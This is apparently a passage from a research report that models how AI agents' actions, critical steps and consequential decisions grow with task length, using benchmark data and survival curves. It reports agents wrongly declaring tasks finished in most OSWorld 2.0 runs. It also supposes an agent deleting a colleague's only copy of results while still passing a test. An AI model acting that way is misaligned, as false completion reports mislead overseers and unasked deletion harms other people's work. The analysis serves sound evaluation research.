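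Data on the tools available to agents are only indirect evidence of how the count grows with task length. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) analyzes 177,000 tools and classifies them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act, and by whether they reach a narrow environment, such as one specific service, or a general one, such as a web browser. It also tracks how the mix of tools that developers create changes over time. A growing proportion of action tools would mean that agents can change more things, but showing that they do so more often on longer tasks would require data on tool calls from runs of known length.

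A direct test would compare the state-changing share on short and long tasks twice, first with the same permissions for every task and then with permissions matched to each task's scope. If the share rose with length only in the second comparison, wider access would be the likely cause. If it didn't rise in either, wider access would contribute nothing.

**Interacting items.** A project with k open items, such as supplier contracts or database migrations, has k(k − 1)/2 pairs that might conflict. If an agent opened one item per hour and kept them all open, and one pair in twenty conflicted in a way that forced a consequential choice, a 10-hour task would involve about 2 such choices and a 40-hour task about 39.

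| Task length | Open items | Pairs | Decisions from conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 4 | 6 | 0.3 |
| 8 hours | 8 | 28 | 1.4 |
| 16 hours | 16 | 120 | 6 |

Each doubling of task length multiplies the number of decisions by more than four, and the growth exponent approaches 2 as the task grows. This happens only if items stay open and any item can affect any other. Closing contracts as they are settled, or designing software so that most components never interact, removes most of the pairs of items that could affect each other.

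Teams of agents provide some indirect evidence on whether pairs multiply like this. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course et al., 2026) trained a language model to work as an organisation in which a chief-executive agent hires up to eight specialists, who all share files and a message board with it. If every agent dealt with every other, the share of working time spent on coordination would rise in proportion to the number of colleagues each agent has. That share was 12% with one specialist, so it would be 96% with eight. If agents instead dealt mainly with their superiors and subordinates, as in a reporting tree, it would be 21%. The measured share with eight specialists was 30%, much closer to the tree. The number of pairs exchanging direct messages also grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of specialists.

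These teams avoided most of the possible pairs, but they had at most nine members. Zarov and colleagues also cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which a team of a hundred agents organised itself into two tiers on one kind of task and stayed flat on another. Larger teams may therefore also form hierarchies, depending on the work. Messages between agents are only a proxy for conflicts between parts of a task. A better test would record how many items were open at each consequential decision and whether the decision arose from a conflict between two of them. If decisions per item stayed constant as more items opened, the pairwise model would be wrong.

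**Retries.** Longer tasks offer more chances for something to go wrong, and recovering from an error takes further actions. How fast these accumulate depends on how far back the agent goes. Suppose each step fails 2% of the time. If the agent repeats only the failed step, a task of n steps takes n/0.98 actions on average, so retries add about 2% at every length and leave the exponent unchanged. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the expected number of actions is

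(0.98^(−n) − 1) / 0.02

which is 11 for a ten-step task, 87 for a fifty-step task and 327 for a hundred-step task. Doubling the task from fifty steps to a hundred nearly quadruples the actions, and the growth keeps accelerating.

Retries raise the number of consequential decisions only if the repeated steps include such decisions. Rereading a file adds none, but resending a payment after a lost reply adds one each time. Undoing earlier work can also add some, since each corrective call changes state. In an experiment by Zhai and colleagues, a simulated user changed the request partway through a run. An agent that undid everything and restarted discarded 11.4 completed actions per run and made 3.4 calls to reverse or compensate for earlier ones. An agent that went back only to the earliest action in conflict with the new request discarded 0.8 actions and made 0.8 such calls, with results about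 as good. The method of recovery can therefore change the count considerably on the same task.

Retries don't change the growth exponent if the ratio of realized to required length is the same for short and long tasks. If the ratio rises with task length, an investigator can remove the repeated operations from the logs and check whether the superlinear growth disappears.

**Sub-agents.** A managing agent can divide a long task among others, which multiplies the actions in the run. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares single agents with several kinds of team across 260 configurations and six benchmarks. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task. Teams whose members worked independently averaged 11.4, teams under an orchestrator 27.7, and hybrid teams, which combined an orchestrator with messages between peers, 44.3. A power law fitted to these averages gives

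turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

for n agents, which is clearly superlinear in the number of agents. The fit uses averages for each type of team, however, and hides large differences within a given size. With three agents, independent teams averaged 11.4 turns and teams that debated among themselves averaged 26.1. For a single agent, the formula gives 5.5 turns, well below the measured 7.2. The experiments also gave every system the same budget for reasoning, about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per trial, so a turn in a hybrid team was about a sixth as long as a single agent's.

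The exponent of 1.724 describes how turns grow with the number of agents, not with task length, because the benchmarks held the tasks fixed while the teams grew. Converting it to an exponent for task length requires knowing how team size changes with length. If a fixed team's turns grew in proportion to task length, and team size doubled with every sixteenfold increase in length, the combined exponent would be about 1 + 0.25 × 1.724, or 1.43. If team size stayed constant, the exponent would be 1.

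Many of the extra turns may also be agents talking to each other. In one of the benchmarks, set in Minecraft, a single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, but only the third agent's work was necessary. Dividing work this way increases the number of actions but lowers the share that change state, so state-changing actions grow more slowly than total actions.

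Zarov and colleagues found a similar contrast in their organisations. Reads of the shared archive grew slightly faster than the number of specialists, and traffic in public channels grew faster still. Lines of code grew only as the number of specialists to the power 0.41, so going from one specialist to eight multiplied the code by about 2.3. The increase was almost fourfold on open-ended tasks, where the exponent was 0.66, and less than twofold on tasks with a fixed answer or specification, where it was 0.31. Some of the shortfall from proportional growth may come from leaving the chief executive out of the count. If output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole team, the fit would give an exponent of about 0.73. Lines of code are also a crude proxy for changes to state, because one line that deletes a table can matter more than a thousand others.

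Adding agents would raise the number of consequential decisions much more if each agent could pay, publish or deploy on its own than if all such actions had to go through one of them. Researchers could test this by running the same tasks with teams of different sizes and counting the changes each team makes outside the team. If larger teams took more turns but made no more of these changes, the extra agents would not be adding consequential decisions.

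### Why two task lengths are not enough

Suppose an investigator finds an average of one consequential decision on one-hour tasks and three on four-hour tasks. All four of the curves below pass through both points, although the exponent between the points is ln 3 / ln 4, or 0.79, which looks like sublinear growth.

| Model | Formula | At 16 hours | At 64 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | 5.28 × (1 − e^(−h/4.76)) | 5.1 | 5.3 |
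| Power law | h^0.79 | 9 | 27 |
| Fixed commitments plus a constant rate | 0.33 + 0.67h | 11 | 43 |
| Fixed commitments plus interacting pairs | 0.87 + 0.13h² | 35 | 547 |

Two measurements are just enough to set each formula's two adjustable constants, so no data is left to test the formula itself. At 64 hours, the formulas' predictions differ by a factor of about 100. Even superlinear growth is still possible, because a fixed number of commitments makes the early part of the curve look flatter than the later part.

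A third measurement at sixteen hours would easily separate saturation from interacting pairs. Telling nine decisions from eleven would take about twenty runs at that length, even if the first two averages were exact and the counts varied only by chance. With measurements at more lengths, the investigator can plot the count against task length on logarithmic axes. A power law gives a straight line, saturation bends towards flat, and a fixed number of commitments plus a constant rate bends upward until its slope approaches 1. The bend appears only if the tasks are long enough, and human times are least reliable for long tasks. Random errors in task length also pull a fitted exponent towards zero, so a linear relationship can look sublinear.

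The short and long tasks should also be of the same kind and attempted by the same agent. If the one-hour tasks are bug fixes in a disposable environment and the sixteen-hour tasks are product launches, the slope between them mostly reflects the difference between bug fixes and launches. Bulk work should be treated separately, because under METR's rule on repetition it would raise the count sharply without changing h.

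The models can also be checked without fitting a curve, by looking at when decisions occur within runs. Decisions that arise at a constant rate should be spread evenly through the work, while those that come from first contact with a new system should be concentrated early. Late decisions could come from a single submission at the end or from conflicts among a growing number of open items. Comparing runs of different lengths would distinguish the two causes, because a longer task would still have one submission but many more conflicts.

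## What success rates suggest about the number of critical steps

A step is critical if a mistake there can make the whole task fail. An agent should fail more often on tasks with more critical steps, so the decline in success rates as tasks lengthen might show how quickly these steps accumulate. Success rates, unlike counts of decisions, are available for tasks of many lengths.

### The half-life model

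Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute a human would need for the task. A two-hour task then amounts to two one-hour tasks in a row, and the agent has to succeed at both. If S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, then

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

for any two lengths a and b. The only continuous falling curve with this property is an exponential:

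S(t) = e^(−λt) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

Here λ is the hazard, the rate of failure per unit of human time, and T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, which works like a half-life. The success rate is 50% for tasks at the horizon, 25% at twice that length and 12.5% at three times.

A chain of critical steps would produce this curve. If a task has M such steps and the agent makes a fatal mistake at each with probability q, its chance of success is (1 − q)^M, or roughly e^(−qM). This chance falls exponentially with task length if M grows in proportion to the time the task takes a human and q stays the same, so the half-life model corresponds to a growth exponent of 1. Ord plotted an exponential curve over METR's results for six agents and judged that it fitted about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable constant instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that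 agents seldom recover from earlier mistakes.

Even if the model is right, the curve gives only the product of M, the number of critical steps, and q, the error rate per step. A 50% success rate could come from about 7 critical steps with a 10% error rate, 69 with a 1% error rate, or 693 with a 0.1% error rate. The number of critical steps in a task therefore can't be determined from success rates alone. Success rates can show how that number grows with task length, but only if the error rate per step is the same on short and long tasks.

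### Comparing the 80% and 50% horizons

The half-life model makes a prediction that is easy to check. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives

T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.32

so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the ratio was 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But the ratio is low for other models too. A later version of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), puts 80% horizons at a quarter to a sixth of 50% horizons.

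The usual next step in survival analysis is a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard change with length:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If fatal mistakes arise independently, the chance of making none is e^(−m), where m is their expected number. Under the Weibull curve, m = 0.69 × (t/T₅₀)^k, so the expected number of fatal mistakes grows as task length t to the power k. We can calculate k from the 50% and 80% horizons as k = ln(0.32) / ln(T₈₀/T₅₀).

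| Model | 80% horizon | 50% horizon | Ratio | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life model | | | 0.32 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15 min | 59 min | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 min | 4 h 49 min | 0.09 | 0.48 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3 h 6 min | at least 16 h | at most 0.19 | at most 0.69 |

With k at 0.48, doubling a task's length multiplies the expected number of fatal mistakes by 1.4 instead of 2. An agent would succeed at 26% of tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 6% under the half-life model.

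Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant hazard rate in February 2026, after another researcher fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found a shape parameter, k, significantly below 1 for every model (mostly around 0.6) and about 0.37 for humans. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded that an agent's hazard rate falls as it gets further into a task. If the error rate per critical step were constant, a k of 0.6 would mean that a task sixteen times as long has only about five times as many critical steps.

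The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks because METR derives both horizons from one curve with two adjustable constants. As METR (2026) explained in a note on the limits of its method, a change in performance on very hard tasks can therefore move the 80% horizon. The ratio depends only on the curve's slope β, and the implied k is always 0.82 × β, so the table restates METR's fitted slopes.

Those slopes also shift with the fitting procedure. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, refitted the same data release with a slightly different procedure and got a 50% horizon of 132 minutes instead of 289. The 80% horizon barely changed, so the ratio rose to 0.25 and the implied k to 0.81. On METR's enlarged suite, Zhao's slope for the same model implies a k of 0.65. Opus 4.5's k is therefore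 0.48, 0.65 or 0.81, depending on the tasks and the fit. The direction is more consistent, since the ratio is between 0.10 and 0.29 in all 15 of Zhao's fits for the strongest models, below the half-life model's 0.32.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

A low ratio could also arise without a declining hazard if some tasks are harder than others per minute of human time, because averaging them together would give the same pattern. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

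If half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour for a given agent, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours, the agent's average success rate falls to 80% at about 40 minutes and 50% at about three hours, assuming a constant hazard within every task. The ratio of these times is 0.22, which implies a k of 0.75. An investigator would report that the number of fatal mistakes grows more slowly than task length, although it grows in proportion to length in every task. The average curve flattens because the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they are a few hours long, and the remaining successes come from easy tasks, where success falls slowly.

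METR's tasks do vary this much. GPT-5, for example, always solved some of the tasks near its horizon and never solved others. Across 26 AI systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That share would have been about 60% if success depended only on the system and how long the task takes a human.

Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, estimated how much this variation affects the 80% horizon. Moss gave each task its own difficulty, then calculated the horizon both for a task of average difficulty for its length and for a task picked at random. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the horizon was 21 minutes for the average task and 0.8 minutes for the random one. For what was probably Opus 4.5, the horizons were about 110 minutes and 5 minutes, while METR's figure was 42 minutes. A statistician who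 works with METR replied that a similar model of his own gave 80% horizons about twice METR's for recent leading models. He suggested that Moss had counted errors in the estimates of how long tasks take humans as differences in difficulty.

The average-difficulty figures are more useful for judging how mistakes accumulate within a task because they exclude differences in difficulty between tasks. Dividing them by METR's 50% horizons on the enlarged suite (60 and 320 minutes) gives ratios of 0.35 and 0.34, close to the half-life model's 0.32. We would expect this agreement if mixed difficulty explained most of the shortfall, but it is only suggestive because the numbers come from two different analyses.

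### Repeated attempts at the same task

No amount of data from single attempts can show how the hazard changes within a task. Zhao proved that any Weibull curve with k below 1 could come from tasks that all have constant or even rising hazards. The same is true of METR's curve when its slope is 1 or less. A fitted k of 0.6 is therefore a lower bound on the exponent within tasks, which could be 0.6, 1 or 2.

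Repeated attempts help because they hold the task fixed. With a constant hazard, an agent is as likely to succeed in both of two attempts as to succeed once at a task twice as long, since (2^(−t/T₅₀))² = 2^(−2t/T₅₀). This is true of easy and hard tasks alike, so it is also true of their average if the mix of difficulty is the same at every length. The task length at which both attempts succeed half the time should then be half the ordinary horizon. In general, requiring both attempts to succeed should shorten the horizon by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is more than two if the hazard declines within tasks and less than two if it rises.

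Zhao estimates the factor at about 1.4 for Opus 4.5 on the original suite, which implies a k of 2.2, with a 95% interval from about 1.25 to 4.9. The single-attempt curve had implied a k below 1. Zhao also cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of runs in groups of four. If the hazard were constant, the horizon for succeeding in all four runs would be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon, but it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average across models.

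In Zhao's main analyses, no model's interval showed a declining hazard. The five strongest models on the original suite showed a rising hazard, both in Zhao's basic analysis and in a comparison of runs from different batches, which avoids shared technical faults. When Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed people on, three of the five still showed a rising hazard. The result is less stable on the enlarged suite, where nine of the ten strongest models show a rising hazard on all tasks but none do on the human-timed tasks alone.

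A k above 1 would mean that expected fatal mistakes grow faster than task length. Zhao points out that this could happen because errors compound during a run, or because a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. The first explanation also requires a long task to behave like a short one that continues, which METR's data can't test because each task has only one length. Neither explanation requires longer tasks to have disproportionately many critical steps, since the error rate at each step could rise instead. The repeated runs undermine the case for sublinear growth much more than they establish superlinear growth.

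### Does the error rate per step stay constant?

Experiments with artificial tasks can vary the number of steps directly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no planning, and every step is critical because one wrong sum makes the total wrong.

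If a model gets each step right with probability p and never recovers from an error, it completes ln(s)/ln(p) steps with success rate s. It has an even chance of completing 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. A small gain in accuracy can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model can complete, even if the number of critical steps per hour of work stays the same.

In practice, the error rate did not stay constant. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake dropped below 50% within 15 turns. Sinha and colleagues traced part of the decline to the model's own earlier errors. The more wrong answers they inserted into the record of previous turns, the lower the accuracy at turn 100. Larger models handled long records better but were still prone to this effect, which the paper calls self-conditioning.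 Versions of Qwen3 trained to reason before answering were not prone to it, and their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong.

Reasoning models also completed far more steps in a single response. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add up 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one per 10,000 steps and would have had an even chance of completing roughly 6,800 steps without an error. Its 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was 2 hours 17 minutes, so at the same error rate, those tasks would need to contain about 50 critical steps per minute of human work. METR's tasks much more likely contain far fewer critical steps, some of them far harder than addition.

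Later work found that errors became more frequent as runs went on, though it tested older models. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested nine models on four artificial tasks of up to 32 steps. A curve assuming a constant error rate fitted best, out of three candidates, in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. But average step accuracy in long runs fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. In one task, the agent used a tool to follow a chain of links, finding each link only when it reached the one before. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded 87% of the time with eight links and 13% with 16, where a constant error rate would have given 76%. The results are noisy, since a smaller model did better with 16 links than with four.

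Mittal also projects average success of 42% at eight steps and 24% at a hundred, citing a mean reliability of 61% per step. A single chain with that reliability would succeed only 2% of the time at eight steps. The projection makes more sense as an average over models and tasks with very different reliabilities. If so, mixed difficulty again makes the average curve flatten with length, even though accuracy within runs gets worse.

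The two studies support different ways of handling the record of earlier steps. Sinha and colleagues found that removing it reduced self-conditioning in models that didn't reason first. In Mittal's experiments, shortening the record and carrying forward a summary of the current state made success fall faster as tasks grew longer. Earlier steps can contain both misleading errors and information the agent still needs, so the error rate per step depends partly on how a developer manages the agent's memory.

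In more realistic tasks, the mix of errors also seems to change with length. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in web browsing, operating systems, databases and robotics by inserting necessary steps or joining tasks together. In more than 3,100 runs with GPT-5 variants and Claude models, performance fell sharply as tasks grew, and planning errors and forgotten instructions made up more of the failures. A longer task can therefore have harder steps as well as more of them, and an exponent fitted to success rates combines both effects. For example, if fatal mistakes grew in proportion to length while the error rate per step grew as length to the power 0.3, the number of critical steps would grow only as length to the power 0.7.

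### Fatal mistakes and consequential decisions

Even if we knew how the number of critical steps grows, we wouldn't know how many of them are consequential. Wang, Bai and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to find and buy wireless headphones for under $200, which takes at least eight actions, from searching to checking out. Setting the wrong price filter can make the task fail, but the agent can change it at any time before it commits the money at checkout. In another of their examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer is complete, which makes the task fail and leaves no way to recover the data. An agent that misreads a web page and reports the wrong comment as the most popular also fails, but it changes nothing.

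Success rates also change with the agent's ability, even when the task's decisions stay the same. If a new model raises success on a task from 50% to 80%, the expected number of fatal mistakes falls from 0.69 to 0.22. An agent buying headphones still has to decide whether to pay for them, and the new model will reach that decision more often if the old one tended to fail before the checkout.

Like decision density, success rates leave out harm that doesn't affect the score. An agent could free disk space for a build by deleting a colleague's only copy of some results and still pass the automatic test. Training on such tests would reduce the mistakes that break builds but not the deletions, so success rates could rise without harmful acts becoming less common.

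## Benchmark runs: actions taken per hour of human work

The growth exponent is the sum of three exponents. The first, a, describes how an agent's actions increase with task length. Two versions of the same benchmark allow a rough estimate of it. OSWorld 1.0 tests agents on short jobs in ordinary desktop applications, such as a spreadsheet or an image editor. Its successor, released in June 2026, consists of 108 much longer workflows. *OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares the two versions.

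| | OSWorld 1.0 | OSWorld 2.0 | Ratio | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median human time | about 2 minutes | about 1.6 hours | 48 | |
| Mean actions per task | about 30 | 318 | 10.6 | 0.61 |
| Mean applications per task | 1.35 | 2.44 | 1.8 | 0.15 |

Each exponent is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of 48. At these rates, doubling a task's length multiplies the actions by about 1.5 and the applications by about 1.1. The agent takes roughly 900 actions per hour of human work on the short tasks and 200 on the long ones. Consequential decisions would then grow in proportion to task length only if the number of them per action grew as task length to the power of about 0.4.

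The comparison uses median human times but mean action counts. If OSWorld 1.0 has a few long tasks, its mean time is well above two minutes and the true ratio of human times is smaller than 48. The exponent for actions would be 0.74 if the ratio were 24, and 0.52 if it were 96. Growth would therefore remain sublinear even if the ratio were off by a factor of two, but the exponent would change enough to matter in a projection.

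In one of the long tasks, the agent has to claim the costs of a conference trip. It reads the expense policy, opens receipts in a mailbox, finds the employee number in an earlier claim, checks the charges against a bank account and writes a script that assembles three attachments. It fills in the first page of the claim at step 290 and submits the claim at step 492. Of the steps that Yuan and colleagues describe, only the submission commits the user to anything.

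The run used five applications, but the agent used most of them to look things up or prepare documents, so the number of applications is a poor measure of the number of commitments. Some of the increase in applications also comes from the agents' own choices. About 65% of the long tasks require two or more applications, but agents used two or more on 76%.

### The same tasks with different agents

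The exponent of 0.61 comes from Claude Opus 4.7 taking one action per turn. Other agents took very different numbers of actions on the same 108 tasks. Some used batching, where the model issues several actions in one turn, usually without looking at the screen in between.

| Agent | Actions | Turns | Tasks completed | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, batched | 150 | 95 | 13.0% | 0.42 |
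| Claude Opus 4.8, single actions | 191 | 191 | 18.5% | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single actions | 318 | 318 | 13.9% | 0.61 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 482 | 103 | 20.6% | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 597 | 161 | 18.2% | 0.77 |

GPT-5.5 took a quarter as many actions as Opus 4.7 with batching, partly because it seldom works through the visible interface. It spent 78% of its effort on code, file operations and direct calls to applications, where one command can replace dozens of clicks. Opus 4.7 split its effort about evenly between such commands and the mouse and keyboard. One action by GPT-5.5 can therefore change much more than one by Opus 4.7, so its lower count does not mean that it did less.

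Batching nearly doubled the number of actions Opus 4.7 took and halved its number of turns. Part of the increase in actions may come from the benchmark's limit of 500 turns per run. Within that limit, an agent that takes four actions per turn can take four times as many as an agent that takes one.

Batching also makes the number of turns smaller than the number of actions, whereas the two are equal when an agent takes one action at a time. The number of actions limits how many changes the agent can make, while the number of turns limits how often it can look at the result and reconsider. If a batch fills in five fields and presses "submit", the agent submits the form before seeing whether the fields are right. Turning batching on could therefore leave the number of submissions unchanged while removing most of the chances to stop one.

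All five exponents in the table use the same baseline of about 30 actions on the short tasks, although some of these agents would have taken more or fewer. Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *CUA-Speedrun* by running the same agents on both benchmarks with the same infrastructure. They count each click, typed string, key combination or requested wait as one action. Reasoning effort is a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts.

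| Agent and reasoning effort | Actions, OSWorld 1.0 | Actions, OSWorld 2.0 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5V Turbo, none | 22 | 79 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, medium | 35 | 253 | 0.51 |
| GPT-6 Astra, high | 20 | 149 | 0.52 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, medium | 69 | 832 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 24 | 316 | 0.67 |

Across 18 matched combinations of model and effort, the exponent runs from 0.34 to 0.67. This is better evidence for sublinear growth than the original comparison, because a change of agent can't explain it. The exponents still depend on the assumption that the long tasks take people 48 times as long as the short ones. Aggarwal and colleagues used 50 short tasks and 52 long ones, selected to reproduce the agents' scores on larger sets. The median human times for the selected tasks may give a different ratio.

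Opus 5 took 13 times as many actions on the long tasks as on the short ones, so its actions would be proportional to human time only if the median long task took a person about 27 minutes. That would be much shorter than is typical of the full set of 108 tasks, about 70% of which take more than an hour.

### Required and realized length

These counts include every action the agents took, including retries and detours, not just the actions the tasks required. If agents took 1.5 times as many actions as required on short tasks and 3 times as many as required on tasks 48 times as long, this increase alone would add 0.18 to the exponent.

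Required length depends on the work and the available tools, so it measures what longer tasks will require of any agent. Realized length also depends on the agent's skill and how its developer set it up, and Aggarwal and colleagues found that both can change it a great deal.

On the short tasks, Kimi K3 at its highest effort and GPT-6 Astra at high effort both scored 89.6%, but Kimi K3 took 54 actions per task and GPT-6 Astra took 20. Gemini 3.8 Flash took 20 actions at low effort and 51 at high effort, and scored slightly worse at high effort. But an older model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, took more actions at low effort than at medium, partly because it kept trying to enter spreadsheet text with key combinations instead of typing it.

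The number of actions also depends on how quickly the agent receives screenshots. When Aggarwal and colleagues cut the delay between an action and the next screenshot from a few seconds to a few hundredths of a second or less, GPT-6 Astra at low effort took 27 actions per task instead of 19 and scored about the same. The screenshots often arrived before the application had responded. In one run, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot that didn't show it, and had to request another.

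It is less clear whether such overhead grows with task length. GPT-6 Astra at high effort is a useful baseline because it scored high with few actions. Opus 5 took 1.2 times as many actions as Astra on the short tasks and 2.1 times as many on the long ones. For Muse Spark the ratio rose from 3.5 to 5.6, but for Gemini 3.8 Flash at medium effort it stayed at about 1.7. Some of the steeper exponents may therefore reflect detours that become more common on long tasks. If so, the exponent for the number of actions a task requires would be closer to Astra's 0.52.

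The number of actions in a run can also understate what the task needs, because agents sometimes give up early. Yuan and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label the behaviour in each run on the long tasks, and people then checked the labels. The agent stopped prematurely or wrongly declared that it had finished in 80% of Opus 4.7's runs and 83% of GPT-5.5's. Repeated attempts at recovery appeared in 91% of Opus 4.7's runs and 57% of GPT-5.5's, including many of the same runs. A single run can therefore include wasted actions and still lack the ones needed to complete the task.

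A crude correction divides the actions by the share of the work done. Opus 4.7 earned 49% of the available credit on the long tasks, while leading agents complete about 80% of the short ones. If actions rise in proportion to credit, Opus 4.7's exponent increases from 0.61 to 0.74. GPT-6 Astra at high effort earned 75% on the long tasks, so its exponent increases only from 0.52 to 0.57. These corrections may be too small, because the last part of a task often involves finding and fixing earlier mistakes and so may take more actions than its share of the credit suggests.

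### What the step limit hides

The 500-turn limit is a more serious problem for the original comparison. If actions grew in proportion to human time, a task 48 times as long as one with 30 actions would take 1,440 actions, but an agent taking one action per turn would have to stop at 500. The largest exponent that could have been measured for such an agent is 0.73, and only if it had used all 500 turns on every task.

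Yuan and colleagues judged that the 500-action limit, or a time limit, substantially held back 26 of Opus 4.7's 108 runs. If all 26 stopped at exactly 500 actions, the other 82 averaged 261. If each of the 26 had needed 1,000 actions, the overall exponent would be 0.69 instead of 0.61. For growth to be linear, they would have had to average more than 5,000. The limit therefore probably makes the exponent too low, but it is unlikely to hide linear growth. It also can't explain GPT-5.5's low exponent, since it held back only one of that model's runs.

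A step limit distorts a count of consequential decisions more than it distorts a count of actions, because many tasks end with the action that commits the work. The agent with the expense claim submitted it eight steps before the 500-step limit. A slightly slower agent would have taken almost the same number of actions but reached the limit before submitting the claim.

The longest tasks raise a further difficulty, because agents failed nearly all of them.

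| Human time | Tasks | Opus 4.7 completed | GPT-5.5 completed | Sonnet 4.6 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

No agent in the table completed any of the 17 longest tasks, so every action count for those tasks comes from a failed run. Completing them could take far more or far fewer actions than the agents took. Stronger agents should reduce this problem. In Aggarwal and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort earned 76.9% of the credit in about 53 turns per task, far below the limit of 500. Repeating the comparison with only its completed runs would come much closer to measuring how many actions the tasks require.

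### Short and long tasks within OSWorld 2.0

Comparing tasks within one benchmark avoids some of the differences between the two versions, but the human times are rough. Two annotators gave each task a range, such as 10 to 30 minutes or 2 to 5 hours, and Yuan and colleagues combined the midpoints. They classed tasks as easy if a person would need under 30 minutes, medium up to two hours, and hard beyond that.

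Agents took more steps on tasks that people find harder. Averaged over five agents, 21% of easy tasks took 150 steps or fewer, while none of the hard ones did. The share that took between 301 and 450 steps was 19% for easy tasks and 43% for hard ones. This doesn't show whether steps grow in proportion to human time, because the runs had a step limit. A hard task takes a person at least four times as long as an easy one, and four-fifths of easy tasks took more than 150 steps. If growth were proportional, most hard tasks would have needed over 600 steps, which the limit did not allow.

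The easy tasks are more informative, since the limit mattered less for them. They bear on an alternative to the power law, in which every run has some fixed overhead and actions otherwise grow in proportion to task length. The formula

actions = 24 + 184h

passes through both of the original points, 30 actions at two minutes and 318 at 1.6 hours. It describes linear growth that only looks sublinear because the overhead is a large part of a short run. For a 16-hour task it gives about 3,000 actions, while the power law with an exponent of 0.61 gives about 1,300.

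The formula gives at most 116 actions for a task under 30 minutes, but most such tasks took more than 150 steps. This is only weak evidence against the formula, because one number comes from Opus 4.7 and the other from an average over five agents. The power law doesn't fit much better, giving at most about 157 actions. OSWorld 2.0 seems to require more actions than OSWorld 1.0 would for tasks of the same length, so part of the increase between the two benchmarks probably comes from their design.

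The designers looked for tasks whose difficulty does not come mainly from length. In one, a promotional window drifts across a hotel-booking page. A person closes it without thinking, but an agent working from still screenshots clicks where the window used to be and has to try again. Retries like this inflate the action count on a short task and help explain why 44% of the tasks that were easy for people were hard for agents. Yuan and colleagues conclude that an agent's effort grows with human time roughly as time horizons would suggest, but that its success depends on many other things.

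Their choice of tasks also affects the results for the longest tasks. They excluded workflows that were long only because of repetition or because they combined unrelated jobs, so the exponents here describe only single, connected projects. Bulk work would push the exponent towards 1.

### Benchmarks that fix the number of commitments

A benchmark can also fix the number of irreversible actions in advance. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 153 everyday tasks on live websites, such as buying goods, booking appointments and applying for jobs. A person first did each task and marked the one request to the website that would make it final. When an agent sends that request, a browser extension records and blocks it, so nobody receives a real order or application.

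This arrangement works only if the irreversible act comes last. If a task required the agent to book a flight and then use the booking number to reserve a seat, blocking the first request would make the second impossible. Zhang and colleagues therefore left out tasks with a chain of irreversible steps. Every remaining task requires exactly one irreversible step, however long the task takes, so the growth exponent for required commitments is zero by construction. Other benchmarks that run safely on live websites probably have the same bias, so constant commitments in such a benchmark would be weak evidence about work in general.

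ClawBench also shows why the number of tokens a model processes is a poor measure of how many actions it takes. The eight models averaged between 1.2 million and 5.8 million tokens per task. A model normally rereads the record of the run at every turn, so if nothing shortens that record, total tokens grow roughly with the square of the number of turns. A fivefold difference in tokens might then correspond to little more than a twofold difference in turns. Models that used more tokens also didn't reliably complete more tasks. Gemini 3 Flash used the most and passed 19% of the tasks, while Qwen 3.5 used less than half as many and passed 26%.

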